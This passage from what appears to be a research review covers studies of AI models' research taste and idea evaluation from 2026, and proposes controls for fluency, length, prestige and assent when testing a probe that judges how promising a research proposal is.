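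*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) tests models' taste through the ideas they produce. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature published through 2025, and the researchers compared these with human papers from 2026. They measured how often a human paper's problem, motivation, approach and plan had a match among the proposals. The models reached only about 18% of the human level, defined as the 2026 papers' overlap with one another. They matched the papers' problems far more often than their approaches.

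A model can match many published ideas and still propose weak ones. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but its proposals got the lowest ratings when eleven reviewers scored 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 50 for expected success and the human papers 71. The averages for presentation were closer, at 58 and 63. Proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest on expected success, which Zhong and colleagues interpret as a sign that these are weak ideas, not overlooked opportunities.

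There are reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals came from an AI, so their opinions of AI may have affected their scores. People also tend to publish projects that worked, which gives published papers an advantage on expected success. In the study by Si and colleagues, experts' early scores for an idea hardly predicted how the finished project would score. The six models also didn't include the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

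Jie, Chu and Wang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Early-Stage Research Idea Evaluation*, tried to forecast an outcome directly, namely whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper. They fine-tuned BERT on different kinds of information about 16,712 submissions:

| Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Authors' names, positions, gender, country and affiliation | 59.3% |
| A three-sentence summary of the idea, without results | 61.3% |
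| The abstract | 68.3% |

The reported precision and recall imply that the conferences accepted about 42% of the test papers, so rejecting every paper would be right about 58% of the time. The idea alone therefore added only about 3 points, and the abstract, which can mention results, added about 10. The summaries also came from finished papers, so they may describe an idea more clearly than its authors could have at the start.

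### Testing a probe for "promising"

*TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to do it. "Debate is promising" can express either, along with a forecast and a bar. A single probe trained on verdicts would mix these together, so a better test would give each part of the claim its own target:

| Part of the claim | Target | Where the labels come from |
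|---|---|---|
| It will work | The result of a small experiment specified in advance | Running the experiment for every proposal |
| The method is sound | Reviewers' soundness scores | Conference reviews |
| Success would matter | Importance ratings from named experts | A survey, with a separate probe for each expert or group |
| It clears the bar | None | The decision-maker applies their own threshold to the other parts |

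*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine learning proposals rebuilt from ICLR submissions and labeled with the reviewers' soundness scores. The reviewers scored the finished papers, so they may have lowered a score for a flaw in the experiments that the proposal doesn't contain.

The experiment should control for fluency because good writing can look like good research. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) found that AI judges of research ideas were sensitive to writing style and weak at distinguishing the ideas by substance. The researcher could have a separate model rewrite every proposal in both a plain and a polished style, then check that the probe gives both versions roughly the same score. To control for length, the researcher should report how well always picking the longer proposal performs, then test the probe on pairs of equal length.

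To control for prestige, the researcher could remove all names from the proposals and then add a famous laboratory's name to a random half. A soundness score shouldn't change, because the method is the same. A forecast of success could reasonably rise a little, since a well-equipped laboratory is more likely to finish the project.

The control for assent requires the model's own choices, recorded in separate conversations. Suppose experts have compared 400 pairs of proposals. The model's answers match the experts' on 240 pairs (60%), and the probe matches them on 264 (66%), so the probe looks like a better judge than the model. Here is an invented breakdown:

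| | Probe agrees with experts | Probe disagrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with experts (240 pairs) | 225 | 15 |
| Model disagrees with experts (160 pairs) | 39 | 121 |

The probe gives the same answer as the model on 346 of the 400 pairs. It has some extra information, because it is right on 39 of the 54 pairs where the two differ. But when the model disagrees with the experts, the probe sides with the model on 121 of 160 pairs, about three times out of four. Using the probe to check the model's verdict on debate would therefore mostly repeat that verdict.

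A test like this needs more pairs than *TASTE* has. With the same proportions, the probe's lead of 6 points would be about 3.3 standard errors on 400 pairs but only 1.6 on 92.

Finally, the researcher should hold out a whole field. They could train the probe on proposals about computer systems, code generation and computer vision, choose its layer and settings there, and test it on alignment proposals. Otherwise the probe could learn which topics experts currently like, as the decision trees may have done with wireless networks. All proposals from the same laboratory or prompt should stay on one side of the split, to avoid leaks like the one Kirin found. The researcher should also train the same probe on a separate embedding model, as Gilg and colleagues did, to see how much the text alone predicts. For forecasts, the experiments should finish after the language model's training cutoff.

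No published study appears to have done all this, or to have trained a probe on judgments of how promising untested research is. Xu and colleagues came closest with a probe, but they predicted only one overall score at one conference. McCoubrey and colleagues fixed the length of their summaries but didn't hold out a field. Kirin controlled for order, leakage and simple rules, but it used chat replies. Baig and colleagues asked the right kind of question about alignment proposals, but they tested only the models' answers.
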